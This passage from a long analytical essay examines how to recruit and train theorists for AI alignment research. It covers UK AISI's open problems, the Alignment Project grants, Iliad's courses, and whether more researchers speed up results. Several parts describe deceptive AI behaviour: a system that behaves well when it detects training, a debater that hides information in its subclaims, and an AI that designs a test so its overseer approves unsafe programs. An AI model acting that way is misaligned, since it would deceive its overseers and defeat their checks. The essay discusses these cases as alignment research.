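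If each ready subproblem occupied one person, 120 theorists, the lowest figure for a tenfold increase, would need twelve such pages. Some subproblems could occupy more than one person. UK AISI notes that the question about Bob's computing power is several questions, since the number of subclaims, the number of levels and the permitted error each increase the computing power required for a different reason. But other pages may well contain fewer ready problems. On the learning theory page, for example, UK AISI asks what general claims can be made about how language models fail on unfamiliar inputs, and calls for a systematic catalogue of training practices that nobody understands. These are good subjects for research, but a newcomer who chose one would spend the first months deciding what to prove or measure.

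### The record so far

Few of these problems have been public for long, and outright solutions are rare.

| Problem | When posed | Progress | Who made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscated arguments | 2020 | Partial solution in June 2025 | Google DeepMind and UK AISI |
| The right definition of stability | 2025 | Error found, and a new definition in the July 2026 version | Three university computer scientists |
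| No-coincidence conjecture | 2023 | Open in October 2025, with a conditional result and a proposed neural network version | The conditional result's author, and Dunbar and Aaronson |
| Conjecture 5.4 | 2024 | On UK AISI's list of open problems in May 2025 | Nobody yet, as of that list |

In 2024, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras made the first attempt to get round obfuscated arguments by having debaters write out their whole argument in advance. This let an honest debater win efficiently, but it removed debate's main advantage, that a judge need only look at a small part of a long argument. Prover-estimator debate followed a year later, five years after Barnes described the problem.

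The main theorem in an early version of that paper was wrong. The original definition of stability limited how much the probability of a subclaim could change given the answers to other subclaims, whereas the corrected one limits changes in the probability of each subclaim taken alone. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Lijie Chen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun of the University of Texas at Austin found and fixed the error. UK AISI had asked on its page whether the old definition was the right one, so the three also helped to answer a published question.

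This is the best evidence so far for UK AISI's plan to recruit from established disciplines. University complexity theorists could find a serious mistake in a theorem about AI safety because the theorem was a precise piece of complexity theory. The mistake also shows that even a problem with a published solution may need more work, and that checking and repairing other people's proofs is some of the work most ready for newcomers.

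Outside help has so far come from a small group. Four of the five university researchers who worked on the corrected theorem or the neural network version of ARC's conjecture are at the University of Texas at Austin. Money that Coefficient Giving granted to Scott Aaronson for work on complexity theory and alignment supported three of the five, including Aaronson. A precise problem alone may not be enough to attract people from other fields, since these cases also involved a well-known professor who cared about the subject and had money to pay others to work on it.

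The slow progress on ARC's conjectures can't show whether they are too hard or merely neglected. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* counts at most ten full-time researchers on the whole subject. A conjecture could stay open for years, even if it were quite easy, once the people who posed it have put it aside.

### What the solutions would be worth

Conjecture 5.4 is probably the easiest of these problems, and its solution would do the least for safety. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors because a deceptive AI system might resemble a model with a backdoor, cooperating whenever it detects signs of training and misbehaving otherwise. The comparison is imperfect because the trigger in their game is random, whereas a deceptive system's trigger would result from its design and training. Relearning the function defeats the attacker in the game, but it might reproduce the deception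 in a real system, because a similar learning process created it. Settling the conjecture with a contrived class of functions would therefore not help anyone inspect a real model. Such a result would fit Wentworth's complaint that researchers prefer tractable problems.

A natural class with a mechanistic defence would be more valuable. If a defender could spot the mechanism a model uses to tell whether it is in training, the same method might work on a deceptive system. Christiano and colleagues also proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for all circuits of polynomial size, because an attacker can scramble a circuit until its workings are unrecognisable. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such scrambling, and a developer could also examine the training data and earlier versions of the model. Christiano and colleagues would like to see variants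 of the game that give the defender this information, but those variants still need to be defined.

Settling the no-coincidence conjecture would mainly help researchers decide what to work on. A proof that a verifier exists would not explain any trained network, and the verifier might accept hints that reveal nothing about a circuit's structure. Still, Dunbar and Aaronson think an accurate verifier would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable traces inside a system. They would take a refutation as evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common, and would then expect to find some inside AI models. ARC says a refutation might lead it to abandon its belief that networks are explainable and to change direction. That might save several researchers years of work on a method that could not succeed.

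A good language for string machines would be further from practical use, but it could support many later results. UK AISI wants guarantees about agents that, unlike AIXI, could run on real hardware. Even with that language, someone would have to show that a trained neural network behaves enough like the agent in the theorem.

Prover-estimator debate comes closest to a method that a developer could use. If its assumptions held almost always and training reached the right equilibrium, the system would answer correctly with probability above $1-5\varepsilon$, or more than 99.5 per cent of the time for an $\varepsilon$ of one in a thousand. But a developer would have to know that real arguments in ordinary language are stable enough. The human judges would have to be free of systematic errors that a debater could exploit, and debaters could still hide information in their subclaims. The 2025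 paper mentions the last two difficulties as areas for further work, and its authors add that the full safety case sketch "has a lot more holes to fill".

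## Programmes that recruit and train theorists

There are three main ways to get more people working on alignment theory. A funder can pay established experts to work on problems stated in the terms of their own discipline, a school can teach alignment to people who already know the mathematics, or an experienced theorist can supervise newcomers on a research project. Most of these programmes are too new to judge by what their entrants went on to achieve, but they do show who is willing to join and on what terms.

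### Grants for established experts

UK AISI set up the Alignment Project, a fund with money from governments, companies and charities, to bring experts from other disciplines into alignment. It opened in July 2025 with over £15 million (about $20 million). Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight the previous year, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

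In the UK government's *The Alignment Project*, the call for applications, the fund welcomed researchers "who may have never considered this topic before". It sorted its questions by discipline, so that a cryptographer or an economist could go straight to the relevant page. A Canadian co-funder's version of the call, CIFAR's *Fonds d'alignement demande de propositions* (2025), lists eleven areas, roughly in order from the most theoretical to the most empirical. The first six are largely mathematical:

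- information theory and cryptography
- complexity theory
- economic theory and game theory
- probabilistic methods
- learning theory
- evaluation and guarantees in reinforcement learning

The other five include cognitive science and the study of networks' internal workings. According to The Alignment Project, some areas had more detailed questions than others mainly because UK AISI and its collaborators had spent more time on them, which is why many of the questions were about debate. Applicants could also propose their own questions.

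Applicants had six weeks to send in an expression of interest. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that it received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It assessed them for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team, and shortlisted 101. The timetable in its *How to apply* allowed only a week between the deadline and the first decisions, so if the institute kept to it, nobody can have spent long on each application.

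Each shortlisted team then worked with a research sponsor for four weeks on a full application, as the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* required. The teams had to improve their plans and budgets and explain more clearly how their results would make AI systems safer. This probably also served as a short course in alignment for people new to the subject. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and the institute announced 60 grants in February 2026. About one in 13 applications succeeded, compared with nearly 60 per cent of those shortlisted.

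By then new backers, including OpenAI with £5.6 million, had brought the total to £27 million. The average grant was therefore about £450,000, and the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* gives the range as £50,000 to £1 million. At that average, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects. With the extra money, the institute found about 27 more worth funding, so at least in this round, a lack of money would have kept out teams that reviewers approved of.

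ELLIS Institute (2026), a German centre for AI research, reported that its grant from the fund would support five full-time researchers for two years to study whether AI models can tell when someone is testing them. No grant was larger than £1 million, so each of those researchers costs the fund at most £100,000 a year. At that rate, £27 million pays for 270 person-years of work, or 135 people for two years. If a quarter of the money went to theory, it would support about 34 theorists, a large addition to a field that had between 12 and 73.

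Grantees can also get computing credits and regular advice from a researcher on UK AISI's alignment team. UK AISI pays them monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones. This arrangement suits a project with a clear plan better than deconfusion, where a researcher may have nothing to report for a year.

### What the theoretical grants are for

UK AISI's announcement doesn't separate theoretical projects from experimental ones. At least four projects are mainly theoretical, judging by what UK AISI and several universities have written about individual grants.

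Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, both economists, hold one of these with several colleagues. They will apply mechanism design and information design to games in which one player is an AI system whose aims may differ from those of the people using it. Mechanism design, best known for its use in auctions, is the study of how to choose a game's rules so that self-interested players produce a good outcome. Information design is the study of how to choose what each player gets to know.

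An example of information design, not taken from the project, shows why such tools might help. Suppose an AI system has written 100 programs, of which 30 are safe, and has the goal of getting as many approved as possible. Its overseer can't tell which are safe, and approves a program only if it is at least 50 per cent likely to be. If the system can design the test, its best choice is one that passes all 30 safe programs and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. A program that passes is then 50 per cent likely to be safe, so the overseer approves 60 programs, half of them unsafe, despite knowing how the test works.

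The overseer can do much better by committing beforehand to approve only programs that are at least 90 per cent likely to be safe. The system's best test then passes the 30 safe programs and only three unsafe ones. This is a version of a standard model by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow. It assumes that the system cannot secretly alter the test after choosing it, which is a strong assumption about a system that wants to deceive its overseer. UK AISI's questions for economists included how sensitive the model is to its assumptions, and whether restricting the form of an AI system's messages could make it reveal more.

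Bergemann and Morris's project also covers "memory design", because developers can control what an AI system remembers in ways that are impossible with people. An employee whose work is checked once a week at a random time can relax after the check. An AI system that forgets everything at the end of each day can't tell whether that week's check has already happened, so it has the same reason to behave well every day.

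The pair were an obvious choice because UK AISI had cited their earlier work on robust mechanism design in its questions. This field looks for rules that work even when the designer knows little about the players, and UK AISI had asked whether the work could help with AI systems that have unforeseen capabilities. So in this case UK AISI wrote a question with particular experts' methods in mind, and those experts applied.

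Two other theoretical grants went to Stanford, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. Ben Van Roy will formulate a general mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk. John Duchi leads a project with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari on what data an AI system needs in order to reflect people's honest preferences. The fourth grant went to two more economists, Alex Smolin and Piotr Dworczak, for "Designing Human-AI Interactions: Misalignment, Robustness, and Trust", according to TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026).

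Some projects mix theory and experiment. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, also at Stanford, are working on a new optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a network's parameters during training. Ordinary optimisers can find good solutions, but it is hard to predict which ones. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca designed the new one so that its behaviour follows a known probability distribution. This might let developers steer training away from simple, misaligned solutions and towards more complex, aligned ones. The grant will pay to test this at a meaningful scale.

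The projects in these five descriptions have to turn a research direction into a semi-formal problem. Van Roy has to build the model before anyone can prove a theorem about it, and Bergemann and Morris are trying to build a framework. None of them starts with a ready problem, such as how much computing power Bob needs in prover-estimator debate. Five descriptions are too few to represent all 60 grants, and complexity theorists may well hold others. But they suggest that UK AISI found outsiders willing to formulate problems as well as solve them, as Irving had hoped. Critics of his team's plan consider formulating problems the scarce skill.

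### No second round so far

Ministers promised a second round of grants for the summer of 2026 in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the UK government's press release for the first round. In March, the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* still told applicants to expect a second round. By August, the institute had changed the notice on the fund's website to say that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to run other grant programmes for academics.

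No second round seems to have opened since. In October the British government announced another £120 million for UK AISI, but *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, in The Straits Times, doesn't mention alignment grants.

UK AISI gave no reason for the change. It may no longer have had the staff. Irving and other members of the team that had run the fund helped to found Sequent, a nonprofit for alignment theory and automated research. Sequent is probably the same organisation as Resolution, since both took their first researchers from UK AISI's alignment team and Timaeus. If UK AISI is short of staff, the first grantees may also find it harder to get the advice they expected.

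The delay probably matters most to the 41 teams that reached the shortlist and got no grant. They had worked with a sponsor for four weeks and had a full proposal, so they would have been among the easiest new researchers to add. Without another round, most will presumably go back to what they were doing before.

### A month of lessons for mathematicians

Iliad, an organisation for applied mathematics in alignment, teaches alignment to people who know the mathematics but not the field. Its Iliad Intensive first ran in London in April 2026. Iliad compares it with ARENA, which trains people to write code for alignment experiments, but the Intensive has more mathematics and less coding. Students attend from ten until six, five days a week for four weeks, and cover one module a day. About 15 researchers wrote the materials, each on a subject they knew.

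| Cluster | Days | Subjects in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 3 | Introduction, alignment in practice, the field |
| Learning | 5 | Deep learning (two days), singular learning theory, training dynamics, data attribution |
| Interpretability | 4 | Machine learning engineering, mechanistic interpretability, in-context learning, abstractions |
| Agency | 5 | Reinforcement learning, coherence and AIXI, agent foundations, reward learning theory, world models |
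| Safety guarantees and their limits | 3 | Debate, hidden messages and backdoors, heuristic arguments |

Students attend lectures, read papers, hold discussions, and do mathematics and coding exercises, which they seemed to like best. On the reinforcement learning day, they could choose between a theoretical problem sheet and ARENA's practical introduction.

The Intensive takes 130 hours in total, at about six and a half hours of study a day. Nearly every strand of theoretical alignment gets one day. A day on debate might be enough for a complexity theorist to start on one of its open questions soon afterwards, but a day on agent foundations is far too little to prepare anyone to work on infra-Bayesianism. The Intensive is probably most useful for helping people choose a strand. Students who do very well can go on to Iliad's research fellowship.

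Iliad chose 16 students from 40 applicants for its April cohort. It looked mainly for mathematical expertise, usually from a degree in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science, and also for research experience, general competence and motivation. But it told one reader, who had taken undergraduate courses in calculus and probability and taught themselves linear algebra and real analysis, that they would probably have got in. It advised another reader, a college student with no research experience, to list the technical books they had read.

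An acceptance rate of 40 per cent is very high for AI safety, where some fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. The rate was high partly because the April course was new and gave applicants little notice. Iliad said that it had written its post about the course partly to attract more suitable applicants, and warned that later cohorts might be more competitive. In early 2026, then, Iliad had a curriculum, teachers and money for stipends, but wanted more good mathematicians to apply.

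Iliad then expanded quickly. After a second London course in June, it scheduled four more for 2026 in *Announcing* (2026): a three-week course in Berkeley in August, then four-week courses in London in September, Berkeley in October and London in November. It said it would select applicants for these four by "estimated mathematical strength". Six cohorts of 16 students, the size of the April cohort, would total 96 people in a year, and six of 30, which Iliad gave as a possible later size, would total 180. Both totals exceed the highest estimate of the number of full-time theorists (73), though many of the students will never become theorists. If Iliad kept accepting 40 per cent of applicants, it would need between 240 and 450 applicants to fill those places.

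Each student gets $5,000 towards travel and housing. The stipends for all six cohorts would cost between $480,000 and $900,000, about as much as one average Alignment Project grant. Iliad also has to pay for teaching and an office, and it provided lunch and dinner in London.

### Mentored research

In mentored research, a newcomer works on a real problem for weeks or months with guidance from an experienced theorist. Iliad's first programme of this kind was a pilot residency with PIBBSS, now PrincInt. According to *Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad*, a listing with AI-generated text, it was for researchers in mathematics, physics and related subjects, who could attend for six weeks in London or take part remotely. They received between $6,000 and $15,000, depending on seniority, and could keep their academic posts. Residents were meant to finish with a research proposal, and the organisers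 offered to help them find philanthropic funding for it.

Six weeks is enough time to write a proposal but rarely enough to prove much. Iliad later split the residency into the Intensive, for teaching, and the Iliad Fellowship, for three months of mentored research. The Fellowship is mainly for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, though Iliad also considers people with similar experience but no doctorate. PrincInt helped run the first Fellowship in the summer of 2026. The second began in London in September, at the same time as an Intensive, and its fellows could attend the lectures. Iliad's announcements don't include the number of fellows or applicants.

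PrincInt's own fellowship, through which Kosoy offered places for 2026, also recruits from disciplines that have little to do with mathematics. Her track at MATS was an earlier version of the same arrangement. According to its MATS page, which dates from 2024 or earlier, applicants needed original theorems, as in her later programmes, and experience of writing up mathematics in a clear academic style. They also needed a background in the theory of computation, probability theory, general topology and functional analysis. They had to have taken a vague description of a mathematical problem and made it rigorous, which is how a research direction becomes a semi-formal problem. Benson-Tilsen and Wentworth think the field lacks this skill, which Kosoy wanted applicants to have already. Applicants also had to solve some mathematical problems.

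In return, scholars got a weekly hour-long group video call, detailed comments on their drafts, and answers to written questions within a day or two. The calls take about a dozen hours over three months regardless of the number of scholars, but reading drafts takes longer, and that time grows with each scholar. This works only for people who can make progress without help for most of the week, so the entrance standard was high partly because the track had a single mentor. The track's known output is five completed projects, which Kosoy later used to show new applicants how difficult her projects were.

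The payments to participants are easier to compare by the month, because the programmes differ so much in length.

| Programme | Length | Support for one person | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, ELLIS grant | 2 years | Up to about $270,000 | Up to about $11,000 |
| PIBBSS × Iliad residency | 6 weeks | $6,000–$15,000 | About $4,000–$11,000 |
| Iliad Fellowship | 3 months | $18,000 | $6,000 |
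| Iliad Intensive | 4 weeks | $5,000 | About $5,000 |
| PrincInt fellowship | 3 months | $12,000 | $4,000 |

A month of an expert's time thus costs at most two or three times as much as a month of a trainee's. The sum for the ELLIS researchers is an upper limit and has to cover their full employment. The trainees' sums leave out the mentors, who may be the more expensive part. If a mentor who could earn $15,000 a month spends a fifth of their time on one Iliad fellow, that fellow costs $9,000 a month instead of $6,000. An established expert may therefore be better value for a problem that complexity theory or economics can already handle, though not for one in infra-Bayesianism.

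### Conferences and workshops

Iliad also runs ILIAD, the conference that Wentworth took as his model, where theorists from different strands can meet. It was first held in the summer of 2024. For the third, in Berkeley in August 2026, Iliad's *Announcing* predicted 150 to 200 participants over five days. Attendance was free, and participants could apply for help with travel. They also proposed and led many of the sessions. The subjects included singular learning theory, agent foundations, debate and computational mechanics, which describes the structure a system must store to predict its inputs.

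The expected attendance was at least twice the highest estimate of full-time theorists, but many attendees are probably students or academics with other jobs. Their presence is useful for recruitment because a physicist, for example, can find out in five days whether any alignment problem suits their methods. Iliad scheduled its August Intensive for the week after the conference so that attendees could stay and learn more.

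MIRI's workshops, which began in the early 2010s, were the forerunner of these events. MIRI invited mathematicians and computer scientists to spend several days working on problems in its own research programme. Participants learned one organisation's view of alignment in some depth, whereas ILIAD offers a choice of several. That choice helps if nobody knows which agenda is right, but people who divide a short event among many agendas have less chance to begin real work on any of them.

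### What the intake figures show

The 800 applications to the Alignment Project are the best evidence so far that experts outside the field will work on alignment if someone pays them. They don't show how many of those experts are theorists, since the fund also supported experiments and work on AI control, which aims to prevent harm from systems that may be misaligned. But even if only one application in ten was theoretical, that would be about 80, and many came from teams.

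Some of this interest is in the money. Academics apply for grants constantly, and a researcher who already studies incentives or optimisers can describe the next project as alignment without changing it much. UK AISI tried to guard against this by judging relevance and by having sponsors question the shortlisted teams about how their work would help. An economist's proof about how to oversee an AI system can still be useful if the economist would have studied the same mathematics anyway, although in that case the grant added little.

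These grants attracted 800 applications, while the Iliad Intensive had 40 applicants in April and Kosoy described interest in her programme as modest. Part of the difference is publicity, since a government announced the fund and Kosoy posted on a forum, but the terms were also very different. A professor with an Alignment Project grant stays in the same department, uses familiar methods and can hire people. Someone joining the Intensive has to go to London or Berkeley for a month for $5,000, and most of Kosoy's mentees would have had to learn a new theory with no job at the end. Terms like these may limit recruitment more than a scarcity of mathematicians does. This supports UK AISI's case more than Kosoy's, because her recruits can't rely on the methods they already know.

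The figures also don't show how many good applicants the programmes turned away. UK AISI rejected about 700 proposals before the sponsors got involved, and it has not said how many of them it would have funded with more money. Iliad rejected 24 people in April. Its standard was low enough then that a self-taught student of real analysis had a good chance, so few of the 24 are likely to have been strong mathematicians. The Intensive was probably short of qualified applicants then, rather than places.

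Trainees who do well will still need somewhere to work. Sequent wants to employ 40 to 80 people within two years, which would make it several times larger than any existing group of alignment theorists, but it doesn't plan to hire or train people who still need substantial mentorship. It says that experienced researchers who could help found new organisations are already scarce, and that by recruiting them it may worsen the shortage and might leave fewer opportunities for juniors. It has asked for ideas about posts, similar to postdoctoral positions, for younger researchers with their own agendas. Until such posts are common, a mathematician could spend four months learning the field through the Intensive and the Fellowship and then have to return to another subject. The Alignment Project's professors already have permanent jobs, but they too may return to their old subjects when their grants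 end.

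## Whether adding researchers adds results

Even if every new theorist found a post, ten times as many theorists would produce ten times the results only if they could all work at once. They can do so when their problems are independent. Ten people who each take a two-year problem can finish in two years what would take one person 20. Other work is serial, meaning that each step needs the result of the one before. A programme of five two-year steps of this kind takes ten years however many people join.

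Extra people can still try different approaches to the same step. Suppose an attempt takes between one and three years, with every length equally likely. The quickest of ten attempts then takes about 1.2 years on average, so ten people would finish the five steps in about six years. One person working alone would take about ten years, so the group would be less than twice as fast.

Most programmes are a mixture. Let $S$ be the length of the serial part in years, and $P$ the number of years one person would need for the parallel part. With $n$ people, the programme takes

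$$T(n) = S + \frac{P}{n}$$

If $S$ is 5 and $P$ is 15, one person needs 20 years, ten people need six and a half, and a hundred still need just over five.

UK AISI's claim that most of its problems are independent implies that $S$ is small. Soares says that researchers don't stack, and Gietelink Oldenziel thinks progress often comes from small groups with very specific knowledge, so both would expect $S$ to be large. On their view, a few people have to develop a central idea for years before many others can help.

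The history of debate gives some support to both sides. The prover-estimator protocol took five years to arrive, and most of the ready problems on UK AISI's complexity theory page build on it. Nobody could have started on those problems in 2023, but once the protocol appeared, several people could have worked on them in parallel. So a list of independent problems shows how much work can be done in parallel now, but not how much must be done in sequence before the next list.

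Kosoy says people can advance her research directions in parallel too, but some later steps depend on earlier ones. She described to Petillo three ways her theory of agents might make AI safer. Researchers could combine it with a future theory of deep learning, use it to design new kinds of AI, or prove that a simple algorithm is safe and build practical systems by analogy with it. One group could work on the theory of agents while another worked on the theory of deep learning, but nobody could combine the two theories until both were far enough along.

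### Two projects by Kosoy's scholars

Kosoy's former scholars at MATS each tried to make one of her ideas rigorous. One project, *Infra-Bayesian Logic*, was an attempt to build a language for partly vague hypotheses. An agent like AIXI could then give more weight to those with shorter descriptions.

A limited version of the language works for finite sets and covers all the examples in the write-up. In one example, a system switches between two states at each step, but has a small, unknown probability of failing to switch. If that probability is, say, at most 10 per cent, an agent that observes nothing can be at least 90 per cent sure of the state after one step, 81 per cent after two and about 73 per cent after three.

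The scholars also wanted a more powerful version that could express statements about other statements. This required an interpretation in which a small change to two hypotheses makes only a small change to their combination. The word "and" made this difficult. Suppose one hypothesis says that a dial points to exactly 5, and another says that it points to 5.1, then 5.01, then 5.001. The two contradict each other however close the numbers get, but suddenly agree when the second also says exactly 5. The scholars tried several interpretations and found none that worked. They didn't know whether the obstacle was a technicality or something deeper.

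The other project was about string machines. Existing algorithms for learning an environment take longer the more states it has, even if the environment is easy to describe. For example, a machine that checks whether the twentieth symbol from the end of a binary string is a one needs about a million states, although the rule fits in one sentence. Cataltepe and Kosoy defined a language that builds such machines out of smaller parts, so that the length of a description is closer to the real complexity of the machine. They proved some elementary results about its speed and what it can express, including conditions under which string machines that create other string machines run in polynomial time.

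The string machines project has had more visible influence on later plans. Kosoy included string machines among nine sample topics for her 2025 programme, and UK AISI has published an open problem about them. In her funding bid, Kosoy named compositional learning theory, which is about how learners can exploit a world made of parts, as one of her group's three main areas. This is evidence of continued interest in the idea, but not that anyone has used the theorems. Infra-Bayesian logic is not among the three areas or the nine topics, though the list of topics was not exhaustive and someone may still be working on it.

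Both projects added something, but both depended on Kosoy. She supplied the idea for the logic and read drafts, and she co-authored the work on string machines. Her own research has moved closer to an established discipline. She is now a doctoral student in Shay Moran's group at the Technion in Israel, and says her doctoral research is the same as her alignment work. Her LessWrong profile lists two papers from 2025, one on infra-Bayesian decision-estimation theory and one on ambiguous online learning.

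### MIRI's small staff

MIRI has the longest record in agent foundations. In a LessWrong comment from around 2021, a MIRI researcher estimated that the institute had employed an average of about four agent foundations researchers over the previous decade, which comes to about 40 researcher-years. The estimate counted only researchers who were public enough for outsiders to judge their progress.

The comment was a reply to Wentworth, who was optimistic about his own plans. The researcher thought Wentworth and MIRI had similar aims, so MIRI's lack of progress should make Wentworth less hopeful, but only slightly, since so few people had been trying. The researcher also thought the problem could well get much more attention over the next decade.

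The lack of a breakthrough is stronger evidence against an approach when more researchers have worked on it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that someone gives agent foundations a 50 per cent chance of being a sound approach, and thinks a sound approach would need an average of 200 researcher-years to produce a breakthrough. If a breakthrough is equally likely in any researcher-year, 40 researcher-years without one should lower the 50 per cent to about 45, and 400 should lower it to 12. If they had instead expected a breakthrough to take an average of 40 researcher-years, the first 40 without one should lower it to 27 per cent.

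MIRI's best-known result is logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Theorists disagree about its value. In a later LessWrong discussion, one participant called it a work of genius but doubted that it helped with alignment more than ordinary philosophy would. Another thought that ten years of agent foundations research had done less than a tenth of the work required.

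The second participant also thought that about a hundred times as many people now worked on anything called alignment, and that most of the newcomers had avoided the real problem. Someone else replied that the useful parts of the field had grown considerably in only three years, though less than many had hoped. Neither gave a count. If the second participant is right, the added researchers have mostly produced results on other questions.

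### When time runs out

If MIRI was right to turn to policy because too little time was left for theory, then time is another possible bottleneck, besides researchers and open problems. If the steps that must be done in sequence take five years and the deadline is in four, adding theorists will not get the work done in time.

If the deadline is slightly later, adding people can make up for some of the lost time. In the example above, where $S$ is 5 and $P$ is 15, the field needs 30 people to finish in five and a half years, but only ten to finish in six and a half. A policy that delayed dangerous AI by that year would therefore help the theory as much as 20 more theorists.

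Kosoy made a similar point about policy, saying it could only buy time. She thought the most important use of that time, in practically any scenario, was to work on theoretical foundations. But her disagreement with MIRI is mainly about how much time theorists would have, and recruiting more of them cannot settle that.

### The Soviet mathematicians

Nobody has run an experiment on whether more theorists produce more theory, but the collapse of the Soviet Union came close to one. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) studies what happened when 336 Soviet mathematicians moved to the United States, mostly after 1992. They added only about 1 per cent to the workforce of about 29,000 active American mathematicians, but they were unusually productive and worked mainly in certain fields.

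Soviet and American mathematicians had worked almost completely separately for decades and had developed different specialities. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. Borjas and Doran could therefore compare Americans whose earlier work overlapped with Soviet mathematics to those whose work did not, before and after 1992. They controlled for individual differences, experience and general trends.

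The Americans plainly gained some new ideas. The share of American citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. He then asked a Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, whose colleagues had done a lot of work on such problems, and expected that together they would solve it. Irving hopes physicists and economists will help alignment in this way.

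Even so, the Americans who worked on Soviet-style subjects published less. The quarter whose work overlapped most with Soviet research produced about a fifth fewer papers between 1992 and 1999 than expected from their earlier careers. Their output of papers in the top 10 per cent by citations also fell by nearly a fifth. Americans who wrote papers with an émigré did not see this fall, but they did not gain either. Mathematicians early in their careers were the most likely to stop publishing.

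Borjas and Doran also describe a fall of around a third in the average American's output, but that figure is the difference between a mathematician whose work overlapped completely with Soviet mathematics and one whose work had no correlation with it. Few Americans were near complete overlap, so the typical loss was much smaller.

To see whether total output grew, Borjas and Doran estimated how many papers the American mathematicians would have published without the influx. They used a different method for each of the two periods.

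| Papers per year | 1992–1999 | 1992–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted without the influx | 9,482 | 7,548 |
| Published by the Americans | 8,875 | 7,399 |
| Published by the émigrés | 371 | 432 |
| Actual total | 9,246 | 7,831 |

The total was about 240 papers a year below the prediction in the shorter period and about 280 above it in the longer one, but neither difference is statistically significant. Borjas and Doran conclude that the émigrés largely filled a gap left by the Americans. The figures for the shorter period support this quite well, since their margin of error excludes a gain as large as the 371 papers the émigrés wrote. The margin for the longer period is too wide to exclude a full gain of 432 papers.

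The most likely explanation is a shortage of jobs. Between 1990 and 1994, mathematics departments that train doctoral students went from 6,008 to only 6,147 full-time faculty with doctorates, and the number fell at the leading departments. Harvard's president and the chair of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in America, and all of them refused. Because the number of jobs was almost fixed, an excellent newcomer often took one that a younger American would have had. Borjas and Doran add that journals have limited space and leading researchers have limited time to absorb new work.

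### Why alignment could do better

Theoretical alignment is hundreds of times smaller than American mathematics was, so a newcomer is much less likely to repeat or displace someone else's work. The number of jobs is also less fixed, and if it grows with the number of theorists, the main reason for the American losses won't apply. Sequent alone hopes to employ dozens of people within two years, whereas American mathematics departments barely grew in four years.

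Whether new researchers compete with existing ones depends on who funds them. A government grant to a complexity theorist with a university post doesn't necessarily take anything from existing alignment theorists. But if a small foundation has money for three agent foundations researchers and a fourth person applies, one of the four goes without. In that part of the field, even a few recruits may compete as the mathematicians did.

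Experts' attention is limited in alignment too. Few people can judge work on infra-Bayesianism, so ten more theorists in that area could write papers faster than anyone could absorb them.

An influx of 1 per cent is also weak evidence of what happens when a field grows tenfold, as UK AISI proposes. Growth on that scale might create journals, university posts and supervisors that a small field can't support, but it might also use up the problems that are ready to work on. Borjas and Doran counted papers and citations, which don't measure whether the field answered its most important questions.

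### A few people produce most of the work

The same data show how unevenly mathematicians produce papers. Between 1978 and 1991, American mathematicians published 6.7 papers each on average, but half published three or fewer. Among those who published anything between 1978 and 2008, the most common number of papers was one, and the most common number of citations was zero. The most prolific published 801 papers. The émigrés to the United States averaged 27 papers between 1992 and 2008, four times the American average, and received about five times as many citations.

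If alignment theory is like this, most recruits will add little and a few will add a lot. Suppose that, of 100 recruits, five produce ten useful results each and the other 95 produce half a result each. The five would account for just over half of the total. If a better selection method doubled the share of highly productive recruits to 10%, 50 recruits would produce about three-quarters as many results as the original 100, at half the cost.

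A funder can do this only by recognising exceptional people in advance. The émigrés would have been fairly easy to recognise, because they had already published about twice as many papers as the mathematicians who stayed behind. But they continued in subjects they knew, while a new alignment theorist may have to change subject. Past work is probably a good guide to how well a complexity theorist will do on debate and a poorer guide for someone learning infra-Bayesianism, and a student who has published nothing has no past work to judge.

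Numbers therefore matter more for beginners. If one in 20 is exceptional, a programme that takes four people has about an 81 per cent chance of finding none, while a programme that takes 100 is almost certain to find at least one. The modest results of a few MATS scholars are thus weak evidence of what a much larger intake would achieve.

One participant in the LessWrong discussion of MIRI's progress said that deep technical problems are usually solved by a few geniuses of the kind that appear only a few times in a generation, by large groups of researchers, or by both, and that alignment had so far had neither. For a serious attempt, this participant wanted a dozen theorists as good as MIRI's best at each of a dozen universities, or 144 people. Another thought that many hundreds of geniuses might be needed. Both numbers are guesses, and the lower one is at least twice the size of the current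 field.

Exceptional people may also help others. Students of Soviet émigrés published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students, although the best students may have chosen those supervisors. An exceptional theorist might also shorten the serial part of the work, which adding people does little to speed up. In the programme with five serial years and 15 person-years of parallel work, going from ten people to a hundred saves about 16 months. If one of the original ten had an idea that halved the serial part, the programme would finish two and a half years sooner.

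## What changes when AI systems can prove theorems

Every estimate so far of how many theorists the field could use assumes that people solve the problems. If an AI system can take a well-specified problem and return a proof within days, the field could get through its ready problems without recruiting anyone to solve them. People would still have to pose the problems and check the answers, and either task could become the bottleneck.

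### The model with cheap solvers

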